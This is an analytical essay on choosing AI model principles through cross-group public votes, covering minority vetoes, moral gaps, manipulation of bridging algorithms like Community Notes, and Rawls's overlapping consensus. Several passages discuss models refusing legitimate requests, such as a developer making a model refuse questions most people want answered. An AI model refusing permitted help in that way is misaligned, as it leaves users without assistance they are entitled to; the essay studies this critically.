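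### The case against minority vetoes

The most practical objection is that a few hold-outs can prevent any agreement. In the example with ten people and 11 statements, the rule Dong and colleagues favour rejects the ten statements that each have 90% support as well as the one nobody approves, so the list is empty. A group that would accept a statement might also threaten to block it to win a concession elsewhere. Dong and colleagues assume that people vote truthfully and leave open how well their rules would work if they didn't.

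Part of the answer is that a proportional veto doesn't let a group block everything it dislikes, because the group must prefer most of the other options to each one it blocks. The example is also extreme, because it has more statements than voters, which lets each person act as a group of one. Dong and colleagues say that a society content with less than proportional protection could reasonably accept all ten popular statements. Organisers can therefore weaken the veto, but they should do so before the vote, when nobody knows which statements this will save.

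A harder objection is that an intolerant minority could use Dong and colleagues' rule to block statements that protect other people. With 1,002 voters and 275 statements, four people who ranked a statement against racism last could block it, even if the other 998 accepted it. A united bloc of 50 could remove its 14 lowest-ranked statements. The public constitution has at least 15 principles that discourage harm, abuse or hatred, so such a bloc could seriously weaken it. The rule does not distinguish between groups that reject a statement because they would suffer from it and groups that want to mistreat others.

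*Finding Common Ground in a Sea of Alternatives* replies that a small group can block only fringe options, such as an insulting summary that a model seldom writes. That is reassuring if the statements a group ranks lowest are also unusual. But the group's ranking doesn't show how popular a statement is with everyone else, and the statement against racism could be the first choice of all 998 other voters. An idea gets some accidental protection if it appears in many statements, because the bloc would have to use part of its veto on each version.

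A more reliable safeguard would be to exempt some basic protections from the veto. *k-Approval Veto* (2025) notes that constitutional democracies protect individuals and groups from very bad outcomes by limiting the majority's authority, and the same reasoning can justify limits on a minority. John Rawls similarly sought agreement only among reasonable views. Somebody would still have to choose the exemptions, and a company that did so would be taking back part of the decision it had given to the public. It should at least publish the exemptions before the vote.

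Vetoes also favour whatever happens when no principle is selected. A group that likes the model's existing behaviour can preserve it by blocking changes, while a group that dislikes it needs everyone else's support to change it. Majority rule has less of this bias, because 51 people out of 100 can either change a policy or keep it.

A veto is less useful to minorities than it first appears, because keeping a principle out of the constitution doesn't necessarily change what the model does. For example, if a religious minority blocks the statement "The AI should answer teenagers' questions about contraception", the model may still answer a teenager who asks.

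A vote on responses would give the minority more control. If people ranked four possible replies to the teenager and said which were acceptable, a veto would rule out the behaviour itself. The organisers would need to include a refusal among the four, because some group may find refusing unacceptable too.

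## Divisive moral questions on which the selected principles say nothing

Choosing principles by cross-group agreement can leave a model with no principle on the questions that divide people most. In Anthropic's 2023 experiment, one statement was that the AI should put the common good ahead of the individual, and another was that it should put personal liberty first. Huang and colleagues left out both because the two opinion groups did not agree on either.

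Both values still appear among the constitution's 75 principles. One principle favours responses that encourage the common good, and another favours respect for human autonomy. Suppose a user with an infectious disease asks whether to stay at home for a week without pay. The model has a principle supporting each side, but none for deciding which matters more.

### How the gaps arise

A high threshold makes gaps likely. If every voter agrees with either a statement or its exact opposite, and both opinion groups divide in the same proportions, the more popular statement needs 85% support to pass Anthropic's cut-off of 0.723, so an 80 to 20 split would exclude both statements.

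The selected principles can omit a question even when a large majority agrees on it. Suppose 100 people vote on the statement that an AI should tell terminally ill users about assisted dying, and 63 people in a group of 70 agree, along with 12 in a group of 30. Overall support is 75%, but the statement's score, the product of the two groups' agreement rates, is only 0.36. The opposite statement would score 0.06. Someone who read only the finished constitution couldn't distinguish this result from an even split.

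Some divisive statements failed because overall agreement with them was low. Huang and colleagues list among these a statement against training AI on the principles of diversity, equity and inclusion. Voters did not adopt the other side's rules either, since the organisers' own statements on the needs of marginalised communities and on correcting historical injustices are also missing from the constitution. "The AI should act in support of democracy" is missing too, and Huang and colleagues do not report its score.

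Participants may never have raised some other subjects. None of the 75 principles mentions abortion, euthanasia or animals, although 13 mention humans or humanity. Anthropic's own 58 principles don't mention those three subjects either, so the cross-group filter probably isn't the main reason they are missing. The organisers asked for rules for a chatbot, and few people would think of abortion in that context. A search of the published statements would show whether anyone mentioned it.

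### What the public constitution offers instead

Several principles come close to these subjects, but applying them means first settling the point in dispute:

| Subject | Nearest principles | What they leave open |
|---|---|---|
| Abortion | Avoid harm "to the user or anyone else"; respect human autonomy | Whether a fetus counts as "anyone else" |
| Assisted dying | Discourage self-harm; respect human autonomy | Whether a dying patient's choice counts as self-harm |
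| Farming and animal experiments | Avoid endorsing cruelty | Which common practices are cruel |
| The death penalty | Avoid condoning violence; be law-abiding | Whether a lawful execution counts as violence |

The constitution's main guidance for such disputes is to be balanced. It favours responses that are unbiased "regardless of topic", reflect all sides of a situation, and keep to facts rather than opinion. If a user asks whether abortion is wrong, the model could follow all three principles by explaining the main arguments without taking a side.

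One of the principles favours the response that "most acknowledges more than one correct answer". Even this takes a position of sorts on abortion, because many people who consider it a killing, and many who consider it a basic right, believe there is only one correct answer.

Balance is also little help when the user wants assistance rather than an opinion. If someone asks where to buy abortion pills, the model either tells them or doesn't. Two other principles then matter, one favouring responses that are "as law abiding as possible" and one forbidding advice on unlawful acts. A model that followed them might help a user in one US state and refuse the same request in another. Both opinion groups endorsed obeying the law in general, but nobody asked them whether state legislatures should decide if an AI helps with such requests.

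### How often Community Notes reaches no agreement

Community Notes provides evidence on a much larger scale. In *Timeliness, Consensus, and Composition of the Crowd*, Razuvayevskaya, Tayebi and colleagues (2025) analysed about 1.8 million notes and found that raters had agreed on 11.5% of them, as either helpful or unhelpful. The other 88.5% still had the status "Needs More Ratings". In *From Birdwatch to Community Notes, from Twitter to X*, Mohammadi, Chinichian and colleagues (2025) found a similar share, 87.7%, over the programme's first four years, during which only 8.3% of notes became visible to the public.

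The 88.5% includes notes that few people rated, so it does not measure disagreement. Razuvayevskaya and colleagues mention a shortage of ratings and a lack of diversity among raters, but do not estimate how much each contributes. They report that 69% of posts with several notes had conflicting ones, but that figure measures disagreement among note writers, not among raters.

Another of their results suggests that many notes are missing for lack of attention. Contributors can object that a post needs no note, often because they think the post expresses an opinion. A note was visible on 13.9% of the posts that drew this objection, compared with 4.9% of other posts. This is probably because posts that attract many raters are more likely both to draw an objection and to get a note approved, since the objection itself can hardly have helped.

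R Street Institute gives a partial breakdown of unresolved notes, but only for those written by AI programs. Its data included about 22,500 of these, of which 7,040 lacked ratings. The institute says a filter blocked the other roughly 15,500, or more than two-thirds, because their support was one-sided. This is hard to reconcile with its own summary, where it attributes the backlog mainly to too few ratings. The institute also explains in its report that one-sided support can mean that only one side rated the note, so the 15,500 can't all be counted as cases in which the two sides disagreed.

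#### Politics and elections

Agreement is rarer on politics. X displayed 5.7% of human-written notes on political subjects, compared with 8.9% of all human-written notes and 11.2% of those about celebrities and entertainment. The rate for notes about jokes and satire was also low, at 6.6%, perhaps because raters often thought a joke needed no correction, so a low rate doesn't prove a political divide. X displayed 15.8% of AI-written notes on politics, which suggests that better sources and calmer wording can increase agreement, though the AI programs may also have chosen easier posts.

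Elections seem to be especially difficult. Mohammadi and colleagues cite a report by the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, which found that 74% of accurate notes about the 2024 US presidential election never appeared. In their own data, the post with the most proposed notes was Donald Trump's August 2023 post of his mugshot. None of its 90 proposed notes became visible. But the caption was mostly a slogan about election interference, so some raters may reasonably have thought it needed no correction.

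The evidence from the 2026 midterms is mixed. NewsGuard found that only 13 of about 190 posts with false claims had a visible note, so 93.1% of the posts had none. IBTimes UK's *Elon Musk's X 'Failed' to Flag 93% of False US Midterm Claims* (2026) reported that posts spreading 23 of the 27 falsehoods went unflagged. One false claim was that New York and California had made it illegal for voters to show identification. As The Straits Times pointed out, this is a matter of law that anyone could check. But some of the notes NewsGuard counted as missing may never have been written.

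DiResta describes a clearer failure, involving a rumour that officials had rigged the ballot count against Spencer Pratt in the Los Angeles mayoral election. The Associated Press, the governor of California and law enforcement officials all disputed the rumour. People and AI programs submitted notes, but none passed the rating process. A cross-group rule can apparently fail to settle a factual question once it becomes a test of party loyalty.

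Political notes can still pass in Meta's system. Mantzarlis collected 6,519 notes that Meta displayed in the month before the midterms and classified 1,669 of them as about US politics. Meta does not publish the notes that failed, so nobody outside the company can work out how often political notes succeed.

Most of these disputes were about facts, and the writers could cite evidence. Moral principles can't be supported in the same way, so a constitution is likely to have gaps on divisive subjects at least as often. Where it does, something else has to determine the model's response.

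### What fills a gap in a trained model

Part of a model's response comes from the rest of its training. Anthropic trained two models with different constitutions but the same text and the same human judgements of helpfulness, and both gave survey answers closer to liberals' than to conservatives'.

The sample answers that Huang and colleagues published also include moral views that the constitution doesn't spell out. The Public model's answer to a question about whether to legalise murder was that all human life is valuable and that killing people "against their will" is unethical. An opponent of abortion could cite the first claim in support, and the second seems to leave room for voluntary euthanasia. The answer probably doesn't reflect a considered position on abortion or euthanasia, but a user could reasonably read one into it.

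The model's answer on dogfighting went further than the question required and included the claim that all dogs "deserve to live freely without fear of violence". The principle against endorsing cruelty may have contributed to this condemnation. But Anthropic's constitution had a very similar principle, and the Standard model still avoided the question. Neither constitution settles how a model should answer a user who asks whether slaughterhouses are cruel.

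The developer also influences how the model handles questions the principles don't cover. It chooses the training prompts, decides how to weigh harmlessness against helpfulness, and can give the model further instructions when it releases a product. It could use any of these to make a model more cautious about abortion without changing the public's list of principles.

The user's wording may also affect the model's answer. One public principle favours going along with the user's questions "without filter". A model that followed it might tell one user why abortion is a right and another why it is murder, because each user's question assumed that answer. Huang and colleagues did not test this, but organisers could easily do so by asking the same question with opposite assumptions and comparing the responses.

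When the selected principles don't address a question, refusing to answer may seem neutral. The Public model tended to withhold political opinions but answer controversial questions that evidence could settle. This seems sensible, as long as the model can identify those questions.

A refusal can express a moral judgement. When the Standard model declined to give suggestions about legalising "harmful or unethical acts like murder", it condemned murder while refusing to discuss it. If a model used the same wording about abortion, it would be taking a side. Refusals also affect people unequally. If a model won't discuss abortion at all, a woman looking for a clinic loses more than a woman who plans to continue her pregnancy.

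### Restraint or a hidden decision

There is a good case for deliberately leaving some questions out of a constitution. If 55% of 1,002 voters could write their view of abortion into a model that millions of people use, the other 45% would meet that view whenever they asked about it. Voters can replace a government that passes a law they dislike, but not a company's model. The experiment offers some support for restraint, since both opinion groups endorsed presenting all sides. They may have wanted the AI to leave such questions to citizens, but they endorsed balance in general and never saw it applied to a particular dispute.

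The opposing argument is that leaving a question out of the principles protects existing practice. Most users would see no moral stance in a model giving a chicken recipe when asked, but someone who believes that killing animals for food is wrong would see the model treating it as normal. Adding a warning to every recipe would impose a minority's view on everyone else. The two sides would disagree about which response was neutral, so the model can't avoid favouring one of them.

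Cross-group selection can record moral agreement that already exists, but it is least useful while people still disagree. For example, a cross-group vote among white northerners and southerners in the United States in 1850 would almost certainly have produced no principle against slavery. A model trained on the result might have presented slavery as a matter with two sides. The public constitution does have a principle against endorsing slavery, because nearly everyone now agrees that slavery is wrong.

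Which argument is stronger depends on what the user wants. Restraint is possible when someone asks what to think about assisted dying, because the model can explain the arguments and leave the person to decide. But if someone asks for help to arrange it, the model has to help or refuse. The developer is responsible for the effect either way, and the lack of a principle only hides who made the decision.

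### Remedies and their costs

#### An explicit rule of even-handedness

A developer could turn the general call for balance into a testable rule. If the model writes a persuasive essay for abortion rights, it should write an equally good one against them, with no more warnings or apologies. Readers from both sides could judge pairs of essays without knowing which model wrote them. The test would take fairly few resources and wouldn't require anyone to settle the moral question.

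The main drawback of an equal-treatment rule is that somebody has to decide which questions it covers. Giving equal space to the claim that the moon landings were fake would mislead users. The rule also can't settle requests for practical help, because there is no balanced way to give or withhold a clinic's address.

#### Choice by users or communities

Users could choose settings that reflect their own moral outlook, or communities could train their own models. This would let a vegetarian and a hunter use the same product without agreeing. But many people would probably keep the default, so the developer would still have to choose it carefully. People might also hear only arguments they already accept.

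Letting each user decide also takes a side on the question that divided Anthropic's voters, because it puts individual liberty before the collective. Letting the community decide puts the collective first, which could be hard on dissenters. A gay teenager in a conservative religious community, for example, may have the most to lose from a model that reflects the community's values.

#### A deliberative panel

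A panel could combine deliberation with judgements on particular cases, both of which Huang and colleagues suggest. Its members might hear from doctors, disabled people and religious leaders, then decide how the model should respond to ten requests about assisted dying. They may agree more often on these cases than on a general principle, and any remaining disagreements would at least be about specific requests.

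Whoever chooses a panel's members and speakers can influence its result. People outside the panel won't have heard the same evidence and may see no reason to accept its conclusions. The panel may also fail to agree, in which case the principles would still not cover the question. Expense is probably a less serious problem for a large developer. The 2023 Remesh dialogues cost roughly $10,000 per subject, so 20 subjects would cost about $200,000, though a panel that met in person would cost more.

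#### A vote

Majority voting almost always produces an answer, but on divisive questions it removes the protection for the losing group that the bridging criterion was meant to provide. The result can also look like a clearer mandate than it is. With a random sample of 1,002 people, the margin of error is about three percentage points, so a result of 51 to 49 doesn't show which side has a majority among the public.

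Voting on how the model should handle a subject seems easier to defend than voting on who is right. People who disagree about abortion could vote on whether the model should explain both sides, refuse to discuss it, or give practical help where abortion is legal. The losers would still live with a rule they dislike, but adopting it would not imply that their moral view is mistaken.

#### Developer judgement with published reasons

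The developer can also decide for itself how the model should handle these questions, and explain why. This is the fastest remedy, and it can cover cases that no panel would think of. Anthropic already gives reasons for most of the values in its January 2026 constitution. Published reasons let outsiders find inconsistencies and argue for changes, but don't give them the power to make those changes. A company also has an interest in avoiding bad publicity, which could lead it to make its model refuse requests that most people would want answered.

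A developer that has held a public vote could at least mark which principles came from the vote and which it added. It could also publish every statement that failed, with the approval rate in each opinion group, so readers could tell an even split from a blocked majority. The paper by Huang and colleagues gives only six failed statements as examples, although anyone can calculate the rest from the votes they published.

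Even-handedness is probably enough when users want arguments or opinions, but requests for practical help need a decision. A panel that judges particular cases seems the best way to reach one. Until the panel decides, the developer has to use some rule, so it should publish that rule and label it as its own.

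## Manipulation and instability of cross-group votes

In a majority vote, every ballot counts the same, so a cheater needs many extra ballots. Under a bridging criterion, a vote's influence depends on where the voter appears to stand, which the software often infers from their other votes. Colluding voters who appear to come from opposing sides can make a statement look widely acceptable. If they appear to belong to a small group, they can block a statement that nearly everyone else supports, using the same power that protects real minorities.

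Bridging is harder to manipulate than a simple vote count because adding votes from one side has little effect. But people who appear to come from opposing groups may not need many votes to change the result.

### How few ratings it can take

*Gaming Consensus* (Selvam, Baxter and colleagues, 2026) measured how easily coordinated raters could change a result in Community Notes. Five of the seven authors work or have worked on the system at X. The simulations used real Community Notes ratings up to January 2025. The simulated accounts were spread across both sides of the viewpoint scale solely because of how they had rated other notes.

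For notes less than two weeks old, the researchers then estimated the smallest number of extra ratings that would lift each one over the threshold for public display, a score of 0.40:

| Notes scoring below | Share that fewer than ten extra ratings could lift over the threshold |
|---|---|
| −0.05 (the level for "Not Helpful") | 0% |
| 0.13 (the lowest quarter) | 0.5–1.0% |
| 0.24 (the lower half) | 7.0–10.7% |
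| 0.40 (every note below the threshold) | 27.2–31.6% |

The study's headline figure of 10.7% assumes that coordinated accounts could reach the extremes of the scale. The simulated accounts did not, so 7.0% is better supported. Either way, the notes at risk are mostly mediocre ones near the threshold rather than ones that both sides have already rejected.

Selvam and colleagues also found that a "Not Helpful" rating can occasionally raise a note's score. The model in effect fits a straight line to the ratings across the viewpoint scale, and the score depends on the line's height in the middle. If everyone who has rated a note is on one side, a bad rating from someone even further out on that side tilts the line, which can raise it in the middle. The bad rating then counts as evidence that people on the other side would approve of the note, though none of them has rated it.

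A vote on AI principles has a serious fault if voting against a statement can help it pass. When the groups are fixed, this can't happen under either Polis's product of group approval rates or the minimum-approval rule, because an extra disagreement can only lower a group's approval rate. But Polis recalculates its groups from the votes, so a disagreement could move someone out of the group where their opposition counts most.

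The simulation covered only the core scoring model. X also looks for accounts that tend to rate together, checks scores without the most active 0.1% of raters, and requires at least four helpful ratings from each side of the scale. Other contributors may rate a bad note down once it appears. But the researchers did not search for the most efficient combination of ratings, so some notes may need fewer ratings than they estimated.

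Ten coordinated ratings cost an estimated $30, nearly all of it for keeping accounts with verified phone numbers. Stricter identity checks would raise the cost but would also shut out some honest contributors. X instead recalculates a note's score using only ratings it requested from contributors, and withholds the note if the result differs too much from the original score. If X asked one contributor in 100, a coordinated group would need roughly 100 times as many accounts to get the same number of ratings into the recalculated score.

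### Campaigns against notes

Hiding a note may be easier than promoting one, since opponents only have to break an agreement. In the simulations in *Community Notes are Vulnerable to Rater Bias and Manipulation* (2025), bad-faith raters could suppress helpful notes when they made up 5–20% of all raters.

Indicator's *Inside a pro-Conservative influence operation on Community Notes* describes what may be the first documented case of political manipulation of the program's ratings. During the 2024 UK election, five accounts worked together against notes on 84 posts by Rishi Sunak, then prime minister, and others tied to the Conservative Party. The accounts rated 97% of the corrective notes on those posts unhelpful, and visible notes disappeared from the posts more often than usual. Indicator did not find out who ran the accounts, and says their objections were sometimes correct.

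Columbia Journalism Review's *As Tech Companies Further Embrace Community Notes* reports a more open campaign, in which a Telegram channel asked its more than 160,000 subscribers to rate a note unhelpful. The note lost its Helpful status after about a day. The magazine's researchers found at least 20 similar appeals by this channel and another. This doesn't prove that the campaigns caused notes to lose their status, because many notes lose it anyway.

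### Notes that disappear after display

Chuai, Lenzini and Pröllochs (2026) found in *Consensus Stability of Community Notes on X* that 13,202 of the 43,782 notes X displayed between late 2022 and mid-2024, or 30.2%, later lost their Helpful status. Notes on posts about politics or health were more likely to lose that status, and notes on posts about science or the economy were less likely to.

The researchers compared ratings in the four hours before and after each note appeared. The number of ratings rose by 17% for notes that lasted and by 90% for notes that later disappeared. The notes that disappeared also gained more net support (helpful ratings minus unhelpful ones), so they would have looked safer than the others in a majority vote.

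The notes disappeared because the extra support came from people who usually agreed with the note's author. Chuai and colleagues used past ratings to identify these allies and the author's usual opponents. After a note appeared, allies rated it more favourably and opponents less favourably, especially if the note later disappeared. Opponents supplied only 7.9% of the ratings in those eight hours, but when the researchers reran the algorithm without the ratings opponents gave after display, the scores of the notes that had disappeared rose the most.

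Chuai and colleagues conclude that partisan or strategic rating explains the disappearances better than poor quality does. The rerun is weak evidence for this, because leaving out objectors raises a score whether or not their objections are sound, and a bridging rule is supposed to count objections from the other side. Some notes would have disappeared without any backlash, because a note can appear after about ten ratings, and a score that barely passes on so few will often fall as more arrive. The researchers acknowledge that their data can't distinguish honest disagreement from coordination.

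### A few very active raters

Results can also depend on a small group of people who aren't cheating. *Hyperactive Minority Alters the Stability of Community Notes* (Nudo, Nemmi and colleagues, 2026) analysed about 184 million ratings by 1.3 million people from January 2021 to December 2025. About 20% of the raters gave 80% of the ratings. Among people who had often rated notes on posts by Democrats and Republicans, the most active tenth were the most polarised, and they mostly favoured the Republican side.

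The researchers removed the most active raters and reran X's published algorithm. Without the top ten, 4,587 of 152,565 visible notes (3%) lost their Helpful status, and 7,768 notes were no longer rated Not Helpful. Removing the top 10,000, about 0.8% of all raters, changed far more. The paper gives this share as 0.007%, apparently because of an error with percentages.

These figures probably overstate the instability of the live system. X normally fixes a note's status after two weeks, but Nudo and colleagues switched that off so every note could change. Very active people also supply many of the ratings, so removing them would change the results even if their views were typical. Removing the same number of ratings at random would show how much of the effect comes from who these people are.

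In a vote on AI principles, the number of statements limits how much influence a person can gain by casting more votes. In Anthropic's experiment, someone who voted on every statement would have cast only about seven times as many votes as a typical participant.

### Rewarding consistency instead of agreement

X's older defence against bad raters was to reward people for agreeing with the outcome. Since September 2022, contributors have had to earn the right to write notes by giving ratings that match the notes' eventual status. *Auditing the Auditors* (Alimohammadi, Huang and colleagues, 2026) argues that this encourages people to guess the result instead of giving their own opinion.

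After the change, the share of raters on the minority side of the viewpoint scale fell from 41.6% to 36.2%. Among 1,202 people active both before and after it, the correlation between their actual ratings and those predicted from their viewpoints fell from 0.79 to 0.53. Both results are consistent with people in the minority beginning to conform. But Twitter was also expanding the programme and changing its criteria at about that time, so the reward may not be the only cause.

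Alimohammadi and colleagues propose giving more weight to people whose past ratings were stable. Their method fits the usual model, measures how far each person's ratings fall from its predictions, and then fits the model again with each person weighted by

weight = 1 / (average squared error)

Someone whose ratings typically differ from the predictions by 0.2 gets four times the weight of someone whose ratings typically differ by 0.4. The predictions already account for viewpoint, so a person can disagree with the majority every time and keep full influence. On ratings from July 2023 to June 2024, the new model's average error in predicting the following week was 5.73% lower than the standard model's, and its median error was 27.99% lower. The new model seems to have improved ordinary predictions much more than it reduced the largest errors.

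Predictable voters aren't necessarily honest, however. A partisan who always votes the party line is easy to predict, and so is a coordinated set of fake accounts. The researchers prove that their weights give the most precise estimates if everyone reports sincerely, but they don't establish how people would behave once they knew the rule. The method would also be hard to justify in a vote on values, because a voter with an unusual mixture of opinions would, for no good reason, count for less than one who fitted a familiar type.

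### Protecting a vote on AI principles

#### Who can vote

Recruiting a sample of voters is probably the best protection against manipulation, because a campaign can't simply send its supporters to vote. For much the same reason, X now checks scores against ratings it has requested. Anthropic's experiment used a recruited sample, so it had this protection.

Open votes, particularly small ones, are easier to manipulate. *Bridging Voting and Deliberation with Algorithms* (2025) describes a consultation on AI regulation in which 104 people voted online. It was run by vTaiwan, a Taiwanese project that uses Polis. If a quarter of the voters had formed an opinion group, five friends who joined it would have made up about a sixth of its members.

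A closed sample of 1,000 people leaves out almost everyone who cares about the result. Organisers could let anybody propose statements and comment on them, then let a recruited sample decide. They could also run an open vote alongside the sample's vote and investigate any statement that scored very differently in the two.

Organisers who recruit participants still need identity checks, since one person may hold several accounts with a survey company or have an AI model fill in the answers. Polis lets organisers require participants to log in. Gelauff collected 271 Polis conversations and excluded only two over doubts about the integrity of the votes, though successful cheating might go undetected. Stricter checks may also make people less frank about religion or politics, because they have just shown identification. A separate organisation could confirm that each voter is a different person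 and pass on only an anonymous code.

Past exercises can't show how well any of this would work against a serious attempt at manipulation. Anthropic adopted one principle from its 2023 vote, so nobody had much to gain by rigging it. Companies, governments and campaign groups would have far more reason to try if a vote controlled the behaviour of a widely used model.

#### Voting more than once

The disappearing notes suggest that agreement can weaken once people know what is about to take effect. Organisers could publish a provisional list, allow time for criticism, and then hold a second vote. New voters are better for this than the original ones, because they test whether the agreement extends beyond the people who first produced it. The known exercises differed widely:

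| Exercise | Who took part | Later vote |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, 2023 | 1,002 recruited Americans | None |
| Remesh guidelines, 2023 | 1,500 or 1,600 Americans per subject | 1,000 new participants voted on the final text |
| *Chain of Alignment*, 2024 | About 600 Americans | About 300 people voted on the revised goals, but not on the rules |
| Israeli and Palestinian peacebuilders, 2024 | More than 100 people working for peace | Participants voted on the final wording |
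| vTaiwan on AI regulation, 2024 | 104 online voters and 44 people who chose to attend a workshop | Workshop participants voted again after discussion |
| OpenAI, 2025 | About 1,000 people in 19 countries | None |

Of these, the Remesh guidelines had the strongest check. A constitution should also have fixed voting dates. Continuous rating suits notes on breaking news, but it would let a campaign remove a principle in a week when few others vote. Organisers should hide the running totals so that voters can't conform to them.

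#### Reporting how close each statement came

Selvam and colleagues count the extra ratings needed to change a note's status, and organisers could publish a similar figure for every principle. In Anthropic's experiment, a statement typically received 90 votes from the larger group and 49 from the smaller. If 80 of the 90 and 43 of the 49 agreed, the statement would score 0.76, above the 0.723 cut-off. If three people in the smaller group then switched from agree to disagree, the score would fall to 0.71 and the statement would be excluded. A statement supported by 89 of the 90 and all 49 would score 0.96, and it would take 13 such switches to exclude it.

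Most of this fragility comes from the high threshold. With a plain count and a threshold of 85%, five switches would remove the first statement. These figures also assume that the groups stay the same, so organisers should recalculate the groups after each change. A principle that three people could remove may still be worth keeping, but readers should know how narrowly it passed.

#### Publishing the votes

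X publishes its code and, after 48 hours, its ratings. This helps anyone planning to manipulate the system, but it also made all four of the 2026 studies described here possible. A vote on principles can avoid most of that trade-off by releasing the data after voting closes, when outsiders can still find suspicious patterns but can no longer use the data to influence the result.

Anyone can use the votes that Huang and colleagues published to calculate how close each of Anthropic's public principles came to failing. The standard Polis export includes the time of each vote, which helps reveal sudden bursts of voting. It doesn't include when moderators accepted or rejected a statement, and organisers should add that.

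They should also mark the votes that Polis adds automatically, which record the author of each statement as agreeing with it. Gelauff used authors' earlier votes to predict their opinions of their own statements, and in 18.5% of the cases he could score, he predicted that the author would disagree. Some of those predictions will be wrong, but people may well submit a view they oppose just to see how others vote. An automatic vote could decide the result for a statement with only ten votes, though it hardly matters among 139.

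## Whether cross-group agreement amounts to Rawls's overlapping consensus

John Rawls used "overlapping consensus" to mean agreement that each side supports because of its own moral convictions, not as a truce. A cross-group vote on AI principles is also a way to look for common ground among people who otherwise disagree. But the votes alone can't establish that an overlapping consensus exists, because even an honest, stable vote that is hard to manipulate may not show why people agreed.

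### What Rawls meant

In *The Idea of an Overlapping Consensus*, Rawls (1987) started from the fact that people in free societies disagree about religion, morality and the purpose of life. He thought this disagreement was permanent, because only an oppressive state could keep everyone committed to a single doctrine. Citizens therefore need principles of justice that don't depend on any one doctrine, and he called a worked-out set of such principles a political conception of justice.

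Such a conception covers only a society's main political, social and economic institutions, and leaves people to decide for themselves what makes a life good. It draws on ideas already familiar in a democracy, such as the idea of society as fair cooperation between free and equal citizens. Rawls later called such a conception "freestanding" because its supporters can argue for it without appealing to a religion or a complete moral philosophy.

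An overlapping consensus exists when people with opposing doctrines all affirm the same political conception for their own moral reasons. In Rawls's example, followers of a religion support basic liberties because they believe faith must be free. Followers of Immanuel Kant or John Stuart Mill support the same liberties because their moral philosophy requires them. The remaining citizens have no complete doctrine but think these political values normally outweigh anything that conflicts with them.

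Rawls's overlapping consensus includes only reasonable doctrines. In a 1997 essay, reprinted in *Political Liberalism* (2005), he counted a doctrine as reasonable only if it accepts constitutional democracy and the laws that a democracy legitimately makes. This excludes people who see politics as a struggle to win the world for the whole truth, but not most religious believers. Rawls thought that Catholicism since the Second Vatican Council, and much of Protestantism, Judaism and Islam, could support a constitutional democracy.

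### How a truce differs, and how it can change

Rawls contrasted an overlapping consensus with a modus vivendi, which he compared to a treaty between two rival states. Each state keeps the treaty while doing so serves its interests, but is ready to pursue its own goals at the other's expense if conditions change.

Rawls's historical example was religious toleration in the sixteenth century. Catholics and Protestants both believed that a ruler should uphold the true religion and suppress heresy. If they accepted toleration, they did so because neither side could win, and whichever side became dominant would have abandoned it. Rawls therefore proposed asking whether the supporters of each view would still back the shared principles if their own side became dominant.

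A truce can turn into an overlapping consensus. Rawls thought that most people's doctrines are loose enough for them to value a fair arrangement before they ask whether it follows from their doctrine. If they later notice a conflict, they may revise the doctrine instead of rejecting the arrangement. Trust also grows as each side sees the other keep to the terms. He suggested that people find it hard to believe that those they have long cooperated with fairly are damned.

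Rawls called this account a conjecture and expected the change to take generations. AI companies revise their principles much faster. Anthropic replaced its constitution in January 2026, and OpenAI reorganised its Model Spec that October. Even if opposing groups accepted such a document as a truce, they would have little time to become attached to it before the next version appeared.

### Where a cross-group vote falls short

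#### Votes record agreement without reasons

Suppose 90% of religious voters and 90% of secular voters agree that an AI should not favour any religion. Polis would score the statement at about 0.81. The religious voters may agree because they believe faith is worthless unless people choose it freely, or because they expect a secular company to write the principles and see neutrality as the best they can get. Their votes would be the same in both cases, but only in the first would they have a reason to keep the principle if they could choose the rules themselves.

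A voter who can't give a reason for their vote isn't necessarily accepting a truce. Rawls thought many citizens, perhaps most, come to support a political conception without seeing any particular connection between it and their other beliefs.

#### Opinion groups are not worldviews

Polis groups people by how they vote. In Rawls's example, the religious believers, the followers of Kant or Mill and the remaining citizens would all vote for liberty of conscience, so the software would have no basis for separating them. The more people with different worldviews agree on the questions asked, the less an organiser can infer about those worldviews from their votes. An organiser who wants to know whether Catholics, Muslims and atheists endorse a principle has to ask people what they believe.

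#### Everyone's vote counts

A cross-group vote includes people who reject democracy or want an AI to serve only their own faith. If one opinion group contained enough of them, they could block a principle of religious equality. Rawls would not have treated their refusal as a failure of consensus. He also wanted to take some matters, including liberty of conscience and the rejection of slavery, off the political agenda so that no majority could reopen them. On Rawls's view, the public constitution's principle against endorsing slavery should not have depended on a vote.

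But if only reasonable people count, somebody has to decide who is reasonable. Besch (2022), in *Patterns of Justification*, points out that Rawls's definition of the word requires accepting liberal political values, so a thoughtful and morally decent person can fail to qualify. A company that excluded voters on these grounds could easily exclude its critics. Counting everyone is easier to defend in practice, provided organisers protect basic rights in some other way.

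#### A list is not a conception of justice

For Rawls, a liberal conception of justice specifies basic rights and liberties, gives them priority over the general good, and ensures that everyone has the means to use them. The public constitution partly resembles this, because it has a principle supporting freedom, equality and fair treatment. But it does not give liberties a similar priority, since the statement that put individual liberty first did not win enough agreement to be included.

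Rawls gives priority only to certain basic liberties. The statement about liberty was broader than that, so a narrower version might have passed. Even then, the 75 principles would still have no order. According to Besch, Rawls required a political conception to order its values well enough to answer all or nearly all fundamental political questions.

Rawls called agreement on principles "worthless" unless people also agree on how to apply them, including what counts as evidence. Two groups may both want an AI to be factual but trust different institutions to establish the facts. They would then have no shared way to tell whether the AI had followed the principle.

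Some organisers have also doubted that separate agreements add up to a consensus. In *Computing consensus*, Connor (2026) quotes Rogier de la Rive Box, who leads a civic association in a small Dutch city. His association tried Polis once and decided not to use it again, because he could find no substantive connection between the statements Polis identified as consensus. Connor argues that the developers of Polis have redefined consensus as a pattern that software finds in people's votes, rather than something people achieve by talking.

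One organiser's disappointment is weak evidence against a widely used platform, and people can agree on several unrelated matters. His complaint is stronger when applied to a constitution, because its principles have to work together.

#### One poll shows nothing about stability

Rawls wanted agreement that would last across generations, but Anthropic's participants voted only once. They also had no power over the model, so the exercise could not show how either group would behave if it controlled the principles. Many Community Notes lose their cross-group approval after publication, which is some reason not to assume that a first result will last.

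### How much agreement AI principles need

Perhaps a chatbot's principles don't need to meet Rawls's standard. He was writing about the basic institutions of a society, which he said people "enter only by birth and exit only by death", but a user who dislikes one chatbot can switch to another. Rawls also limited his rules on political argument to judges, officials and candidates for office when they discuss fundamental questions, and left churches, universities and the media free to reason as they liked.

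A principle about scary stories has little to do with basic justice, so little harm is done if people accept it only as a compromise and one side later drops it.

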